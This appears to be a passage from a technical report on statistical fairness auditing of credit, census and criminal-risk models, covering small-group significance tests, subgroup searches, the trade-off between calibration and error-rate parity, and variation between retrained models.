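To find the worst-treated group, the auditor trains a second model to predict the first model's decisions from the protected attributes alone. If the second model succeeds, the people it picks out form a group with an unusually high or low approval rate. Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is computationally hard in the worst case, even for rules as simple as "Black and female and over 60". Ordinary methods such as logistic regression often work well enough, but they can miss a badly treated group.

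Because the test weights disparities by group size, it allows larger ones for smaller groups. With γ at 0.01, the approval rate of a group with half the population can differ from the overall rate by at most 2 points. The limit is 10 points for a group with 10% of the population and 50 points for one with 2%. A group with less than 1% can never fail the test, even if the model refuses all its members.

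Small groups have noisier rates, but the weighting discounts their gaps more than the noise justifies. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of group size, so multiplying each gap by √P(g) would give every group roughly the same margin of error. This may be why, in the experiments of *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* on Adult and COMPAS (the dataset of Florida defendants), no cutoff for the weighted gap separated the statistically significant gaps from the rest.

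*Maximum subgroup discrepancy* (MSD), which Němeček and colleagues proposed, compares two sets of people, such as those with positive and negative labels. It looks for the group S whose share differs most between the two:

MSD = maximum over S of |P(S | Y = 1) − P(S | Y = 0)|.

If Black women over 60 made up 1% of high earners and 3% of everyone else, their discrepancy would be 2 percentage points. The search uses mixed-integer optimization, which can find the combination of attributes with the largest discrepancy without listing every combination. It also identifies the group, an advantage that *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) stresses.

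Němeček and colleagues tested the measure on the five Folktables tasks in California and on five pairs of states, counting only groups with at least 10 people. The search almost always found the true maximum for the sample within 10 minutes. The estimates also stabilized at smaller sample sizes than those from most standard measures of distance between populations.

Their mathematical guarantee is looser than these results suggest. With d yes-or-no attributes and at least N records in each set, the true discrepancy exceeds the measured one by no more than

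4 × √((2d + ln(2/δ))/(2N))

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. For 14 attributes and 90% confidence, keeping this margin to 5 points takes about 100,000 records per set.

The largest discrepancy was about 0.7 between Hawaii and Maine and 0.3 between Mississippi and New Hampshire. Race alone could explain both figures. White people make up about 94% of the population in Maine and a quarter in Hawaii, and about 93% in New Hampshire and 59% in Mississippi. The search may therefore have returned all or nearly all white people rather than a small intersectional group.

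That would be unsurprising, because MSD also favors large groups. If r is the overall rate of positive labels and r_S is the rate in group S, Bayes' rule gives

P(S | Y = 1) − P(S | Y = 0) = P(S) × (r_S − r) / (r(1 − r)).

The denominator is the same for every group, so MSD ranks groups in the same order as the weighting of Kearns and colleagues when both measure the same outcome. Suppose 40% of all labels are positive. A group with 2% of the records and no positive labels has a discrepancy of 0.033. A group with 40% of the records and a positive rate of 30% has a discrepancy of 0.167, so the search would return the second group instead of the first.

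Both searches pick the most extreme of many noisy results, so the auditor should check the chosen group's gap on records not used in the search. The ACS experiments compared recorded labels and state populations, so an auditor testing a model would have to replace the recorded labels, Y, with the model's predictions, Ŷ.

### Intervals and tests for small groups

A confidence interval shows how much sampling error a measured gap could contain, but the usual formula fails for very small groups. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* compares the usual interval with a Bayesian one on the Adult dataset. The gaps below are the differences, in percentage points, between each group's selection rate and everyone else's.

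| Group | People in test set | Usual interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18, "other" race | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to 48.8 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −27.1 to 4.1 | −17.6 to 17.6 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

The interval for the two girls should be the widest in the table, but the usual formula makes it the narrowest. The model evidently predicted a low income for both, so their measured rate is 0%, and the formula p(1 − p)/n gives a sampling variance of zero. Bootstrapping produces the same interval because every resample also contains only low-income predictions.

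The Bayesian method first treats all rates as equally plausible, then updates them with the observed counts. The size-adaptive test uses this method when there are fewer than 30 positive or negative predictions either inside or outside the group, and the usual formula otherwise. It reports a violation when the 95% interval excludes zero. The exact cutoff made little difference over 20 random splits of Adult, where the test flagged 1,097 gaps with a cutoff of 30 and 1,159 with a cutoff of 1.

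A fixed threshold of 10 points flagged small groups whose intervals included zero and passed some large groups with smaller gaps that were statistically significant. For one small group in COMPAS, the fixed threshold flagged a violation in about half the splits, while the size-adaptive test never did.

Some groups are too small for the test to detect any disadvantage. If a model refuses half of all applicants, at least nine people in a group of 10 must be refused before the difference is significant. If it refuses 90% of applicants, a group needs at least 35 members for the difference to be significant, even if all of them are refused. On Adult, where the model predicts a low income for about 80% of people, the minimum group size is roughly 17.

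An auditor who tests many groups also has to allow for false alarms. With 100 groups and no real gaps, about five will look significant at the 5% level. The *meval* toolbox (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), designed for medical imaging, uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on. The correction limits false alarms but makes real gaps in small groups even harder to detect. The toolbox also uses Wilson intervals, which remain sensible in small samples. For zero approvals out of two, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0% to 66%.

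However, *meval* compares each group with people who differ from it on every attribute, such as women under 25 with men aged 25 or over. For the table that opens this section, it would compare Black men with white women, and Black women with white men. The groups in each pair have the same approval rate, so *meval* would show no gap. Comparing Black men with all other applicants would show a gap of about 27 points.

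### Pooling estimates across groups

An auditor can also steady a small group's estimate by borrowing information from other groups. This differs from merging groups, because each group keeps its own estimate:

pooled rate = w × group's rate + (1 − w) × overall rate, with w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

Here τ² is the true variance between groups, which Lum and colleagues' correction estimates, and σ² is the group's sampling variance. Suppose τ is 5 percentage points and the overall approval rate is 50%. For a group of 25 people, σ is about 10 points and w is 0.2, so a measured rate of 20% becomes 44%. For a group of 2,500, w is about 0.96 and the same 20% becomes roughly 21%.

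Pooling reduces error on average, but it can hide a model's bad treatment of a small group. Pooling toward predictions based on the separate effects of race and sex has the same risk. In the opening example, those effects predict 60% for all four groups, so pooling would shrink the gap the auditor is looking for.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* tests a related idea on Adult, using the recorded labels in the training data as extra information. This narrowed the interval for the two girls from 68 points to 27. But the audit concerns the model's predictions, so if the model treated a small group worse than the labels warranted, this method would tend to hide it.

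### Training that takes sampling error into account

Corrective methods can also treat noise as unfairness. If a method penalizes every gap in the training data, it may reduce a model's accuracy to remove gaps that exist only in that sample. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), by researchers at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, proposes a method called SAFER that mainly penalizes the part of a gap that sampling error can't explain.

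The accompanying measure, *significant excess*, is the distance from zero to the nearer end of a gap's confidence interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. A gap of 12 points has a significant excess of 4 points if its margin of error is 8 points, and zero if the margin is 15.

The researchers simulated groups with a true positive rate of 70%, against 85% in a large reference group, and checked how often their test detected the 15-point gap. The test detected it in about 9% of runs when a group had five people with a positive label, 52% with 30 and 95% with 120. In a related simulation, the test flagged 7% of groups that had no gap, so with five people it flagged a real gap barely more often than it flagged groups without one. In a dataset like Adult, where about a quarter of labels are positive, a group would typically need about 480 people to include 120 with a positive label.

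An audit needs many more people to detect a smaller gap. By the standard approximation, it needs about 73 people with a positive label to have an 80% chance of detecting this 15-point gap, and about 500 to have the same chance of detecting a 5-point gap.

The table shows results for the equal opportunity difference on credit and census data. Each figure is the lowest log loss at which a method at least halved the average significant excess. Log loss measures prediction error and penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

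| Dataset | Groups | Average excess before correction | Log loss, SAFER | Log loss, penalty on every gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 228 | 2.0 points | 0.383 | 0.411 |
| German Credit | 32 | 0.1 points | 0.535 | 0.536 |
| Taiwan | 285 | 0.6 points | 0.448 | 0.453 |
| ACSPublicCoverage | 71 | 9.0 points | 0.520 | 0.522 |

SAFER did best on every dataset, but its lead was substantial only on Adult, where the researchers trained on just 10% of the data to make the groups small. German Credit had almost nothing to correct, since on average only 0.3 of its roughly 31 groups had a significant gap. Some of the German Credit groups also rely on the file's unreliable sex codes.

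The comparison also favors SAFER because it scores all the methods on the measure SAFER was built to reduce. Shrinking real but uncertain gaps in small groups would not improve a method's score.

The paper lists the average group size in Adult's training data as about 20 people, which is the number of records divided by the number of groups. But each person belongs to 15 overlapping groups, so the actual average is about 300, though many groups are far smaller.

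### Small groups and the burden of proof

Himmelreich and colleagues argue that a fairness standard shouldn't be lower for some groups than for others. They mainly object to weighting by group size, since small groups often include people who have historically faced discrimination. They add that this weighting discourages data collection. Suppose a model is 85% accurate overall and 15% accurate for one group. If that group makes up 1% of the records, its weighted gap is 0.007. If the company collects more data and the share rises to 20%, the weighted gap becomes 0.14, assuming the accuracy figures don't change. An auditor could avoid this problem by using the group's share of the population instead of its share of the records.

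Demanding statistical significance raises a similar concern. A test that presumes a model is fair will rarely find against it when a group is tiny, so a company could benefit from having little data. Himmelreich and colleagues accept that this applies to one of their own proposals, which they call the optimist's test. It passes a model unless the data show that accuracy falls below a required level for some group. Their alternative, the pessimist's test, passes a model only if the data show that accuracy is above that level for every group. For a group of n people with measured accuracy m, the tests use the upper and lower ends of

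m ± 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n).

The two tests can single out very different groups as the worst case.

| Dataset | Lowest upper end (optimist) | Lowest lower end (pessimist) |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 81%, for 4,256 white men in their 50s | 69%, for 10 men in their 60s of "other" race |
| Taiwan | 82%, for 2,771 men in their 40s | 70%, for 12 women in their 70s |

The model was correct for 80% of the white men in their 50s and 87% of the ten men in their 60s. The pessimist's test flagged only the ten men, because there were so few of them. Reversing the burden of proof protects small groups, but it can also fail a model that treats them well. Failing the test still gives the developer a reason to collect more data.

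Himmelreich and colleagues checked these incentives on 18 datasets by training models on increasing shares of the records. Scores on both tests tended to rise with more data, so the optimist's test didn't discourage data collection in practice. But this evidence is weak because they measured accuracy partly on records used to train the models.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* addresses the concern about small groups by treating a statistically insignificant gap as unresolved. It recommends publishing the measured gap, its interval, the number of people and the smallest gap the test could reliably have detected. An auditor could also accept more false alarms to detect more real gaps. Where harm seems likely but the group is too small to test, the paper recommends using other evidence, such as which variables the model uses and how the lender makes decisions in practice.

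This answer works well for an audit but less well for training, because SAFER largely leaves unresolved gaps uncorrected. In the simulation, SAFER still reduced small groups' average gap on new data by 7.1 points, compared with 3.7 for the method that penalized every gap, at similar log loss. But the simulated groups all had the same disadvantage with the same cause, so correcting it for large groups probably helped the small ones too. A real small group may have a problem that no larger group shares.

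More data is the most reliable way to reduce sampling error where auditors can get it. Combining the five survey years in Folktables would make most groups about five times larger and cut their margins of error by more than half, provided the gaps stayed stable over those years. Nobody can add borrowers to German Credit, so the gaps between its smallest groups will remain uncertain.

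## Why fairness measures disagree on the same data

Two auditors can test the same model on the same data and groups, with enough records to make sampling error negligible, and still disagree about whether the model is fair. One may check calibration and find no problem, while the other compares error rates and finds a large gap. When base rates differ between groups, any model that makes mistakes will show a gap on at least one common measure.

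### A calibrated score with unequal error rates

Suppose a lender scores 1,000 applicants from each of two groups on their chance of repaying. The lender's data show only whether an applicant's finances are strong or weak, so every score is either 0.8 or 0.2. In both groups, 80% of the people who score 0.8 would repay, and 20% of those who score 0.2 would, so the score is calibrated. It is also as good as the data allow. Half of group A scores 0.8, but only a quarter of group B does. The lender approves everyone who scores above 0.5.

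| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.8: would repay, would not | 400, 100 | 200, 50 |
| Score 0.2: would repay, would not | 100, 400 | 150, 600 |
| Base rate | 50% | 35% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 25% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 57.1% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 7.7% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |

The groups have equal precision, but the equalized odds difference is 22.9 points and the demographic parity difference is 25 points. Good payers in group B are refused more often because more of them look like bad risks in the data.

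Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the equation that links these rates. Each approved person who repays comes with (1 − precision)/precision approved people who don't. If p is the base rate, it follows that

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate.

In the example, the false positive rate is 0.25 times the true positive rate in group A and 0.13 times in group B. If precision is equal across the groups, their true positive rates and false positive rates can't both be equal unless the groups have the same base rate or every approved person repays.

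The result came from a dispute over COMPAS, the risk score given to the defendants in the Florida dataset. The news organization ProPublica showed that Black defendants who did not reoffend were far more likely than white ones to be rated high-risk. The company that sold the score replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Both were right, because the recorded reoffending rates differed, at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

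Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a cutoff. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate. So if x is the average score of people who would repay and y the average of those who would not,

px + (1 − p)y = p, which gives y/(1 − x) = p/(1 − p).

If x and y are the same in both groups, the base rates must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect (x is 1 and y is 0). In the example, x is 0.68 in group A and 0.54 in group B. Kleinberg and his coauthors also proved that the conditions can hold approximately only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

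Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds for a related reason. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) illustrates this with a bank's mortgage decisions. If both groups in the example had a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, the bank would approve 50% of group A and 41% of group B.

### What equal error rates cost

To raise group B's true positive rate to 80%, the lender would have to approve 400 of its 750 low scorers, and 320 of them would default. It could instead refuse 143 of group A's high scorers at random, although 114 of them would repay.

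Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that the impossibility results apply to a single output, so a calibrated score can still lead to decisions with equal error rates if the data are informative enough. In the example, the model could give a score of 0.33 to 143 of group A's high scorers and all 500 of its low scorers. The score would still be calibrated, and the true positive rate would be 57% in both groups, but only because the model had discarded information about group A.

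One study tested a less wasteful method on a US household survey, predicting who could pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later. At a strict lender's cutoff, the most accurate score approved 79.5% of good payers with more than a secondary education and 66.1% of those without. The less wasteful method approved 72.7% of good payers in both groups and raised the lender's loss by 3%. Leaving out sensitive features, a common alternative, approved only 60.3% and 51.8% of good payers, respectively, and the lender's loss was 14% higher than with the most accurate score.

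*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues against equalizing error rates at all. A single cutoff on accurate risk estimates holds everyone to the same standard, while error rates also depend on how many people in each group are far from the cutoff. In the COMPAS data, the optimal way to equalize false positive rates would change the risk cutoff for detention from 25% for everyone to 17% for Black defendants and 31% for white defendants. The objection is strong when the risk estimates are accurate, but an auditor often can't tell whether they are.

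### Three causes of the same gap

Group B's true positive rate of 57% could result from differences between the populations, errors in the labels or a poor model. In the original example, fewer people in group B have strong finances. In a second case, the groups have identical finances and repay equally often, but the lender records late payments as defaults in a neighborhood where 250 members of group B with strong finances live. It wrongly records 150 repaid loans there as defaults, so the model learns to give those residents a score of 0.2. In a third case, the labels are correct, but the model fails to identify 143 people in group B who have strong finances.

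| What happened in group B | Recorded base rate | True positive rate | Recorded as repaying, among low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer people have strong finances | 35% | 57% | 20% |
| The lender recorded 150 repaid loans as defaults | 35% | 57% | 20% |
| The model overlooked 143 people | 50% | 57% | 33% |

Weaker finances and faulty records produce identical figures on all of these measures, so an auditor would need outside evidence, such as the original payment records, to tell them apart. A calibration check would detect the poor model, because low scorers in group B repay more often than their score of 0.2 implies. But if the developer changed that score to 0.33, the model would pass the check while making the same decisions.

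A model can also overlook good payers because the data contain too little information about them. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) linked credit reports to mortgage records and found that a widely used US credit score predicted default less well for minority and low-income applicants, with an area under the ROC curve 7% to 9% lower. For people refused a mortgage, they checked for defaults on other debts, such as car loans. Training a separate model for each group barely helped. Differences in the credit files, such as few loans or a short history, accounted for about half of the shortfall. In their model of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise would cut the gap in approval rates by about half.

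Researchers can easily mistake one cause of disagreement between fairness measures for another. *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (Boddupalli, 2026) studied 1.34 million loans from LendingClub, a US online lender. Its default-prediction model had nearly identical calibration across income brackets, but caught 72.8% of defaulters earning under $50,000 and only 56.0% of those earning over $100,000. Removing income and the loan's interest rate shrank this gap from 16.9 points to 3.6. Boddupalli attributes part of the original gap to bias in the interest rates.

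The results don't establish that. If high earners default less often, a calibrated model will tend to miss more of their defaults, and a low interest rate may reflect a real difference in risk. About three-quarters of the reduction in the gap came from catching fewer low-income defaulters. The share of defaulters caught fell to 62.8% for low earners and rose only to 59.2% for high earners.

The same ambiguity affects census data. Ding and colleagues found a 14.8-point gap in true positive rates between white and Black people on ACSIncome. Such a gap would be unsurprising even for a well-calibrated model, because a smaller share of Black people earn more than $50,000.

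### Tracing a gap to its source

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl et al., 2025) works out which gaps between groups to expect from the best possible model, starting with four simple ways groups can differ.

| Setting | How the groups differ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Different features, but the same chance of a positive label for people with the same features | One group has more graduates, but graduates in both groups earn the same |
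| Outcome shift | The same features, but different chances for people who share them | Graduates in one group earn less |
| Label shift | Different base rates, but similar features among people with the same label | A disease is more common in one group but has the same symptoms |
| Presentation shift | The same base rate, but different features among people with the same label | A disease is equally common but has different symptoms |

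Covariate and outcome shift apply when the features help cause the outcome, as education affects income. The other two shifts apply when the outcome causes the features. Real data can combine several of these shifts. In every setting, even the best possible model can perform better for some groups than for others.

Pfohl and colleagues trace a performance gap by reweighting the whole population to resemble one group in its features, outcomes or scores. They then compare the model's performance on the reweighted population and on the group. If the difference disappears, the quantity they matched explains the gap.

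In the lending example, the true positive rate is 70.6% across both groups and 57.1% in group B, a difference of 13.4 points. Group B makes up a third of the people who score 0.8 and 60% of those who score 0.2, so each high scorer gets a weight of 1/3 and each low scorer 0.6. The weighted population has 200 good payers with high scores and 150 with low scores. Its true positive rate is 57.1%, the same as group B's, so the distribution of scores explains the whole difference. Holding the outcome fixed would not change this result, because a true positive rate already covers only people with the same outcome.

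Features explain performance gaps between groups under covariate shift if the model either ignores group membership or makes the best possible use of it. Outcomes explain the gaps under label shift if the model ignores group membership. Scores explain the gaps in every setting if the model makes the best possible use of both the features and group membership.

### Results by race and ethnicity

Pfohl and colleagues applied the method to five-year survey data from California, with about 950,000 records for ACSIncome and 730,000 for ACSPublicCoverage. They put Hispanic people of any race in one group and merged some of the smallest groups into "Other".

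| Group | Income above $50,000 | Public health insurance |
|---|---|---|
| White | 50.4% | 29.9% |
| Asian | 44.9% | 28.6% |
| Multiracial | 37.4% | 32.3% |
| Black | 32.7% | 50.7% |
| Other | 30.4% | 39.7% |
| Hispanic | 20.0% | 39.3% |

Boosted trees were trained without race and ethnicity, with them as inputs, and separately for each group. On ACSPublicCoverage, the insurance task, adding group membership improved predictions for nearly all groups, and the recorded features generally didn't explain the differences in performance between groups. On ACSIncome, adding group membership improved predictions only slightly, and the features explained more of the differences.

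People with the same recorded features therefore seem to differ less in their chances of a high income than in their chances of public insurance. One likely reason is that the insurance task leaves out household income and access to a spouse's or employer's plan, which may differ between groups.

Some of the contrast between the tasks may also come from how much their features reveal about group membership. ACSIncome includes country of birth, which reveals a good deal about whether an immigrant is Asian or Hispanic. The insurance task records whether someone was born in the US, but not which country they were born in. Pfohl and colleagues show that if features identify a person's group almost perfectly, holding them fixed will explain any gap, whatever caused it.

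Calibration errors were small on both tasks, but without race and ethnicity as an input, the income model was miscalibrated for the "Other" group and the insurance model for nearly every group. Training a separate model fixed the problem for "Other" on ACSIncome, but adding race and ethnicity as an input didn't, perhaps because that group has fewer than 9,000 records.

Passing the weighted comparison, which holds features fixed, doesn't show that a model is good. Under covariate shift, even a model that predicts at random would pass, because it treats people with the same features alike regardless of group. An auditor should also check whether a better model, or one trained separately for each group, would reduce the errors.

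### Explained and justified gaps

A feature can explain a gap without justifying it. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a high school diploma and nobody else, and 80% of group A and 50% of group B have one. Approval rates differ by 30 percentage points, but the gap disappears among people with the same education. If having a diploma doesn't help predict repayment, the lender has no good reason for the rule that created the gap.

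Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, call this error included-variable bias. Their legal example is *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the US Supreme Court rejected an employer's diploma requirement that kept Black workers from promotion and had little to do with the job. Adjusting for diplomas would have hidden the requirement's effect. Adjusting for neighborhood would likewise hide redlining, the practice of denying mortgages in minority areas. The opposite error is leaving out a relevant factor, such as credit scores, which the public mortgage data omit.

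One solution is to estimate each person's risk from all the available information, including race, and compare decisions only among people with the same estimated risk. A diploma that doesn't predict repayment has no effect on the risk estimate, so the 30-point gap remains visible. In data on 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police, this method showed larger racial gaps in searches for weapons than a standard regression did. But it needs a recorded outcome, so it can't be used on the public mortgage file, which doesn't record repayment.

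In ACSIncome, differences in occupation and working hours may explain why a model performs differently for Hispanic and white people. But if employers keep Hispanic applicants out of well-paid jobs, the model picks up that discrimination through occupation, and comparing only people in the same occupation hides it.

The cutoff can also widen a gap that the features justify. In the lending example, base rates and average scores differ by 15 points between the groups, but approval rates differ by 25. *Mind the Gap* (2024) distinguishes a weak form of business necessity, which excuses only the difference already present in the outcome, from a strong form, which also excuses the difference the cutoff adds.

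All these methods rely on the label. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* calls errors in the label perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning, but considers default in lending a case where the recorded outcome is exactly the event of interest. That description doesn't fit German Credit, where a late payment can make a loan "bad". *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) cites a hiring study in which resampling to equalize base rates seemed to produce parity on the usual measures. But a disparity of about 10% remained when the researchers used data from audit studies, which typically send employers matched applications.

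### Selection into the data

Both the ordinary comparison of groups and the weighted one can mislead when people are missing from the data. In one simulation by Pfohl and colleagues, people with a positive label enter the data 50% of the time in one group and 25% in the other, while people with a negative label enter 80% of the time in both. Even the best model trained on these data would give someone with a true 50% chance of a positive label a score of 38% in the first group and 24% in the second. Both scores would look calibrated because the people who would reveal the error are missing from the data.

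A credit model that is calibrated for approved applicants can be miscalibrated for applicants as a whole if loan officers turned people away for reasons that predict repayment but don't appear in the records. If the officers relied only on recorded features, a good model would remain calibrated for all applicants, but selective labels (repayment outcomes known only for approved applicants) could still distort the gap in error rates between groups.

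### Which measure answers which question

Anahideh, Nezami and Asudeh (2021) list 16 fairness measures that an auditor can calculate from the same eight counts, four for each group. Some are duplicates, since a gap in true positive rates is also a gap in false negative rates. They look for other overlaps by sampling many models on a dataset and checking which measures rise and fall together. This can shorten the list, but the choice among the remaining measures depends on the decision at stake.

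In the table, a positive prediction means approval for a loan, or contact from a benefits agency looking for eligible people who haven't enrolled.

| Measure | Lender | Regulator | Benefits agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Does a given score mean the same risk in each group? | Do the scores overstate one group's risk? | How many eligible people should the agency expect in each group? |
| Equal opportunity difference | Do people who would repay have the same chance of a loan? | Do lenders refuse more good payers in one group? | Does outreach find the same share of eligible people? |
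| Gap in false positive rates | Which group's likely defaulters get more loans? | Is one group more exposed to loans it can't repay? | Which group gets more pointless contacts? |
| Demographic parity difference | How much do approval rates differ? | Which lenders need a closer look? | Does the agency contact the same share of each group? |

A lender needs calibration to set prices and cutoffs, but calibration doesn't measure how many good customers the lender is turning away. The lender should also check the equal opportunity difference and, if there is a gap, investigate whether better data would reduce it before changing the cutoffs.

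Regulators usually begin with differences in approval rates. According to Samad and colleagues, the usual measures in housing include demographic parity and adverse impact. These measures can show where to investigate, but a regulator would still need to ask whether the lender's criteria predict repayment.

The best fairness measure for a benefits agency depends on the task. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal false positive rates for detention, where a mistake detains an innocent person. By the same reasoning, an agency doing outreach should focus most on avoiding missed eligible people, while one that suspends payments on suspicion of fraud should focus most on avoiding false accusations. The outreach agency would also need a label for eligibility, which ACSPublicCoverage lacks.

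## Differences between trained models and unstable rankings of corrective methods

Retraining a model can change the measured gap between groups even when the records, groups and fairness measure stay the same. A slightly different sample of people produces a slightly different model, which can also change decisions about individuals. The ranking of corrective methods can likewise change from one training run to the next.

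### How retraining changes decisions

Researchers usually study this variation by *bootstrapping*. They draw n records at random with replacement from a training set of n records, so some appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. They train a model on that sample, repeat the process many times, and compare the models' predictions for the same test set.

Retraining a model can change individual decisions without changing the gap in approval rates between groups. Suppose a model approves 600 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 400 of 1,000 in group B. After retraining, 50 people in each group lose their approval and 50 others in the same group gain it. The gap is still 20 percentage points, but 200 people have a different decision. If the new model instead approved 30 more people in group A and 30 fewer in group B, with no other changes, 60 decisions would change and the gap would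 grow to 26 points.

Cooper and colleagues measure disagreement about individuals with *self-consistency*, the chance that two models from the same training process agree about a person. If B₁ of B models predict a positive label for the person and B₀ predict a negative one,

self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)).

Self-consistency is one minus the share of pairs of models that disagree on a decision. When 101 models split 51 to 50, that share is 5,100/10,100, so self-consistency is 0.495 and the decision is close to a coin toss. When they split 95 to 6, the share is 1,140/10,100 and self-consistency is 0.887. The measure does not depend on the true label, so 101 models that all make the same mistake have a self-consistency of 1.

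### Averaging 101 models

Cooper and colleagues trained 101 models on bootstrap samples for each of ten random splits into training and test data. They kept the training settings fixed, so only the records varied. The experiments cover five types of model. They use COMPAS and most of the datasets in this report: Adult, German Credit, the Taiwan credit card file, three California tasks from Folktables, and 2017 mortgage applications from New York (244,107 records) and Texas (576,978).

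On COMPAS, random forests had a self-consistency below 0.7 for about half of the people in the test set, and close to 0.5 for nearly a quarter. The distribution was almost the same for both racial groups. On Adult, most people scored above 0.9, but the models disagreed more about men than about women, probably because more men have predicted incomes near the cutoff, where a small change in the model can alter the result.

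To reduce the disagreement, Cooper and colleagues let the 101 models vote and had the system abstain when self-consistency fell below 0.75, which happens when 15 or more models differ from the majority. In a second version, each vote comes from a combination of models trained on resampled data. These combinations agree more often, so the system abstains less but makes more errors.

The table gives the false negative rates that Cooper and colleagues report for random forests. The rate for each of the two voting systems covers only the people for whom that system made a prediction.

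| Data | Method | First group | Second group | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: women, men | Individual models, on average | 5.3% | 11.6% | 6.3 |
| | Vote with abstention | 3.5% | 7.6% | 4.1 |
| | Vote among combined models | 4.9% | 10.7% | 5.8 |
| New York mortgages: Hispanic, non-Hispanic | Individual models, on average | 10.1% | 9.4% | 0.7 |
| | Vote with abstention | 3.3% | 2.2% | 1.1 |
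| | Vote among combined models | 8.0% | 5.8% | 2.2 |

Voting reduced the error rates of every group, but on the mortgage data non-Hispanic applicants benefited more, so the gap grew.

The rates for Adult look too low to be false negative rates. Boosted trees missed 42% of white high earners in Ding and colleagues' reconstruction of the same data, so it would be surprising if random forests missed only 11.6% of high-earning men. The paper defines the rate in the usual way, but the figures make more sense as missed high earners as a share of everyone in the group. About 11% of women and 30% of men in Adult earn more than $50,000, so on this reading the models would miss nearly half of the high-earning women and just under 40% of the high-earning men, a gap of about 10 points in the opposite direction.

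### Are most benchmarks close to fair?

Cooper and colleagues conclude that most benchmarks are close to fair, even without a corrective method, once researchers account for the variation between models. Adult is one of two exceptions. The team suspects that many published gaps come from testing only a few models.

Variation between runs is a reasonable concern for small datasets. On German Credit, Han and colleagues found an equal opportunity difference between age groups of 8.3 points, with a standard deviation of 6.1 over ten runs. On the California version of ACSIncome, however, the difference between two racial groups was 6.2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Nearly every run reproduced that gap, so variation between runs can't explain it.

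The conclusion is also about errors, not approval rates. On Adult, the demographic parity difference between men and women is about 17 points and barely changes from run to run, so averaging models wouldn't remove it. In the mortgage data, where the label is the lender's own decision, a small gap is weak evidence that lenders were fair.

If the published rates are shares of everyone in a group, they also make some gaps look smaller. Suppose 40% of each group has a positive label, and a model misses 30% of these people in one group and 20% in the other. The gap in false negative rates is 10 points. As shares of everyone in each group, the false negatives are 12% and 8%, a gap of only 4 points.

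Averaging results across models can hide gaps that affect applicants. If one model wrongly rejects good payers in group A at a rate 6 percentage points higher than in group B, and another model does the reverse, the average gap is zero, but a lender that uses either model has a 6-point gap. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2026) describes how organizations usually deploy one model at a time and later replace it. The new model may still refuse an applicant who, after a first refusal, raised their credit score by 50 points as the lender advised.

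A lender could let the whole set of models vote, but it would then have to decide what to do when the system abstains. On Adult, the models' error rate was about 40% for people on whom the first voting system abstained and 8% for the rest. Individual models had an overall error rate of 17%, so the system probably abstained for about a quarter of people. It abstained more often for men.

Suppose 100 people in each of two groups would repay a loan, and the system abstains on 10 of them in group A and 40 in group B. It approves 90% of the others in both groups, so the reported equal opportunity difference is zero. But 81 good payers in group A are approved automatically, compared with 54 in group B. The 40 good payers in group B on whom the system abstains depend on a loan officer, who may be slower or biased.

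Cooper and colleagues argue that unequal abstention can be better than making more arbitrary decisions about one group, and they rarely found large differences in abstention between groups. Developers can also control abstention directly with the method in *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021), which adjusts a finished model to limit both abstention and the gap between groups. On Adult, abstaining on just 1% of people made the model much fairer without reducing its accuracy.

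### How much do seeds, thresholds and hardware matter?

Retraining matters less when a dataset is large or the methods differ widely. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) compares four methods and finds that changing the random seed matters much less than changing the method, except on a crime dataset with only 400 test records.

The same experiments show that the threshold can matter much more than the random seed. For an ordinary model trained on a version of Adult with altered base rates, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.22 raised the demographic parity difference from 24 to 40 percentage points, while the standard deviation between seeds was 1 to 3 points.

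A model's decisions can change without retraining because computers round numbers differently. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, kept the model, records and threshold fixed and varied only the arithmetic. They used California census and mortgage data, and hospital records. No decisions changed for logistic regression or boosted trees. On one type of computer, 31 of a neural network's 75,763 employment predictions changed, all in the same direction, and 27 of the 31 people were men. None of the 144 audit verdicts on these models changed.

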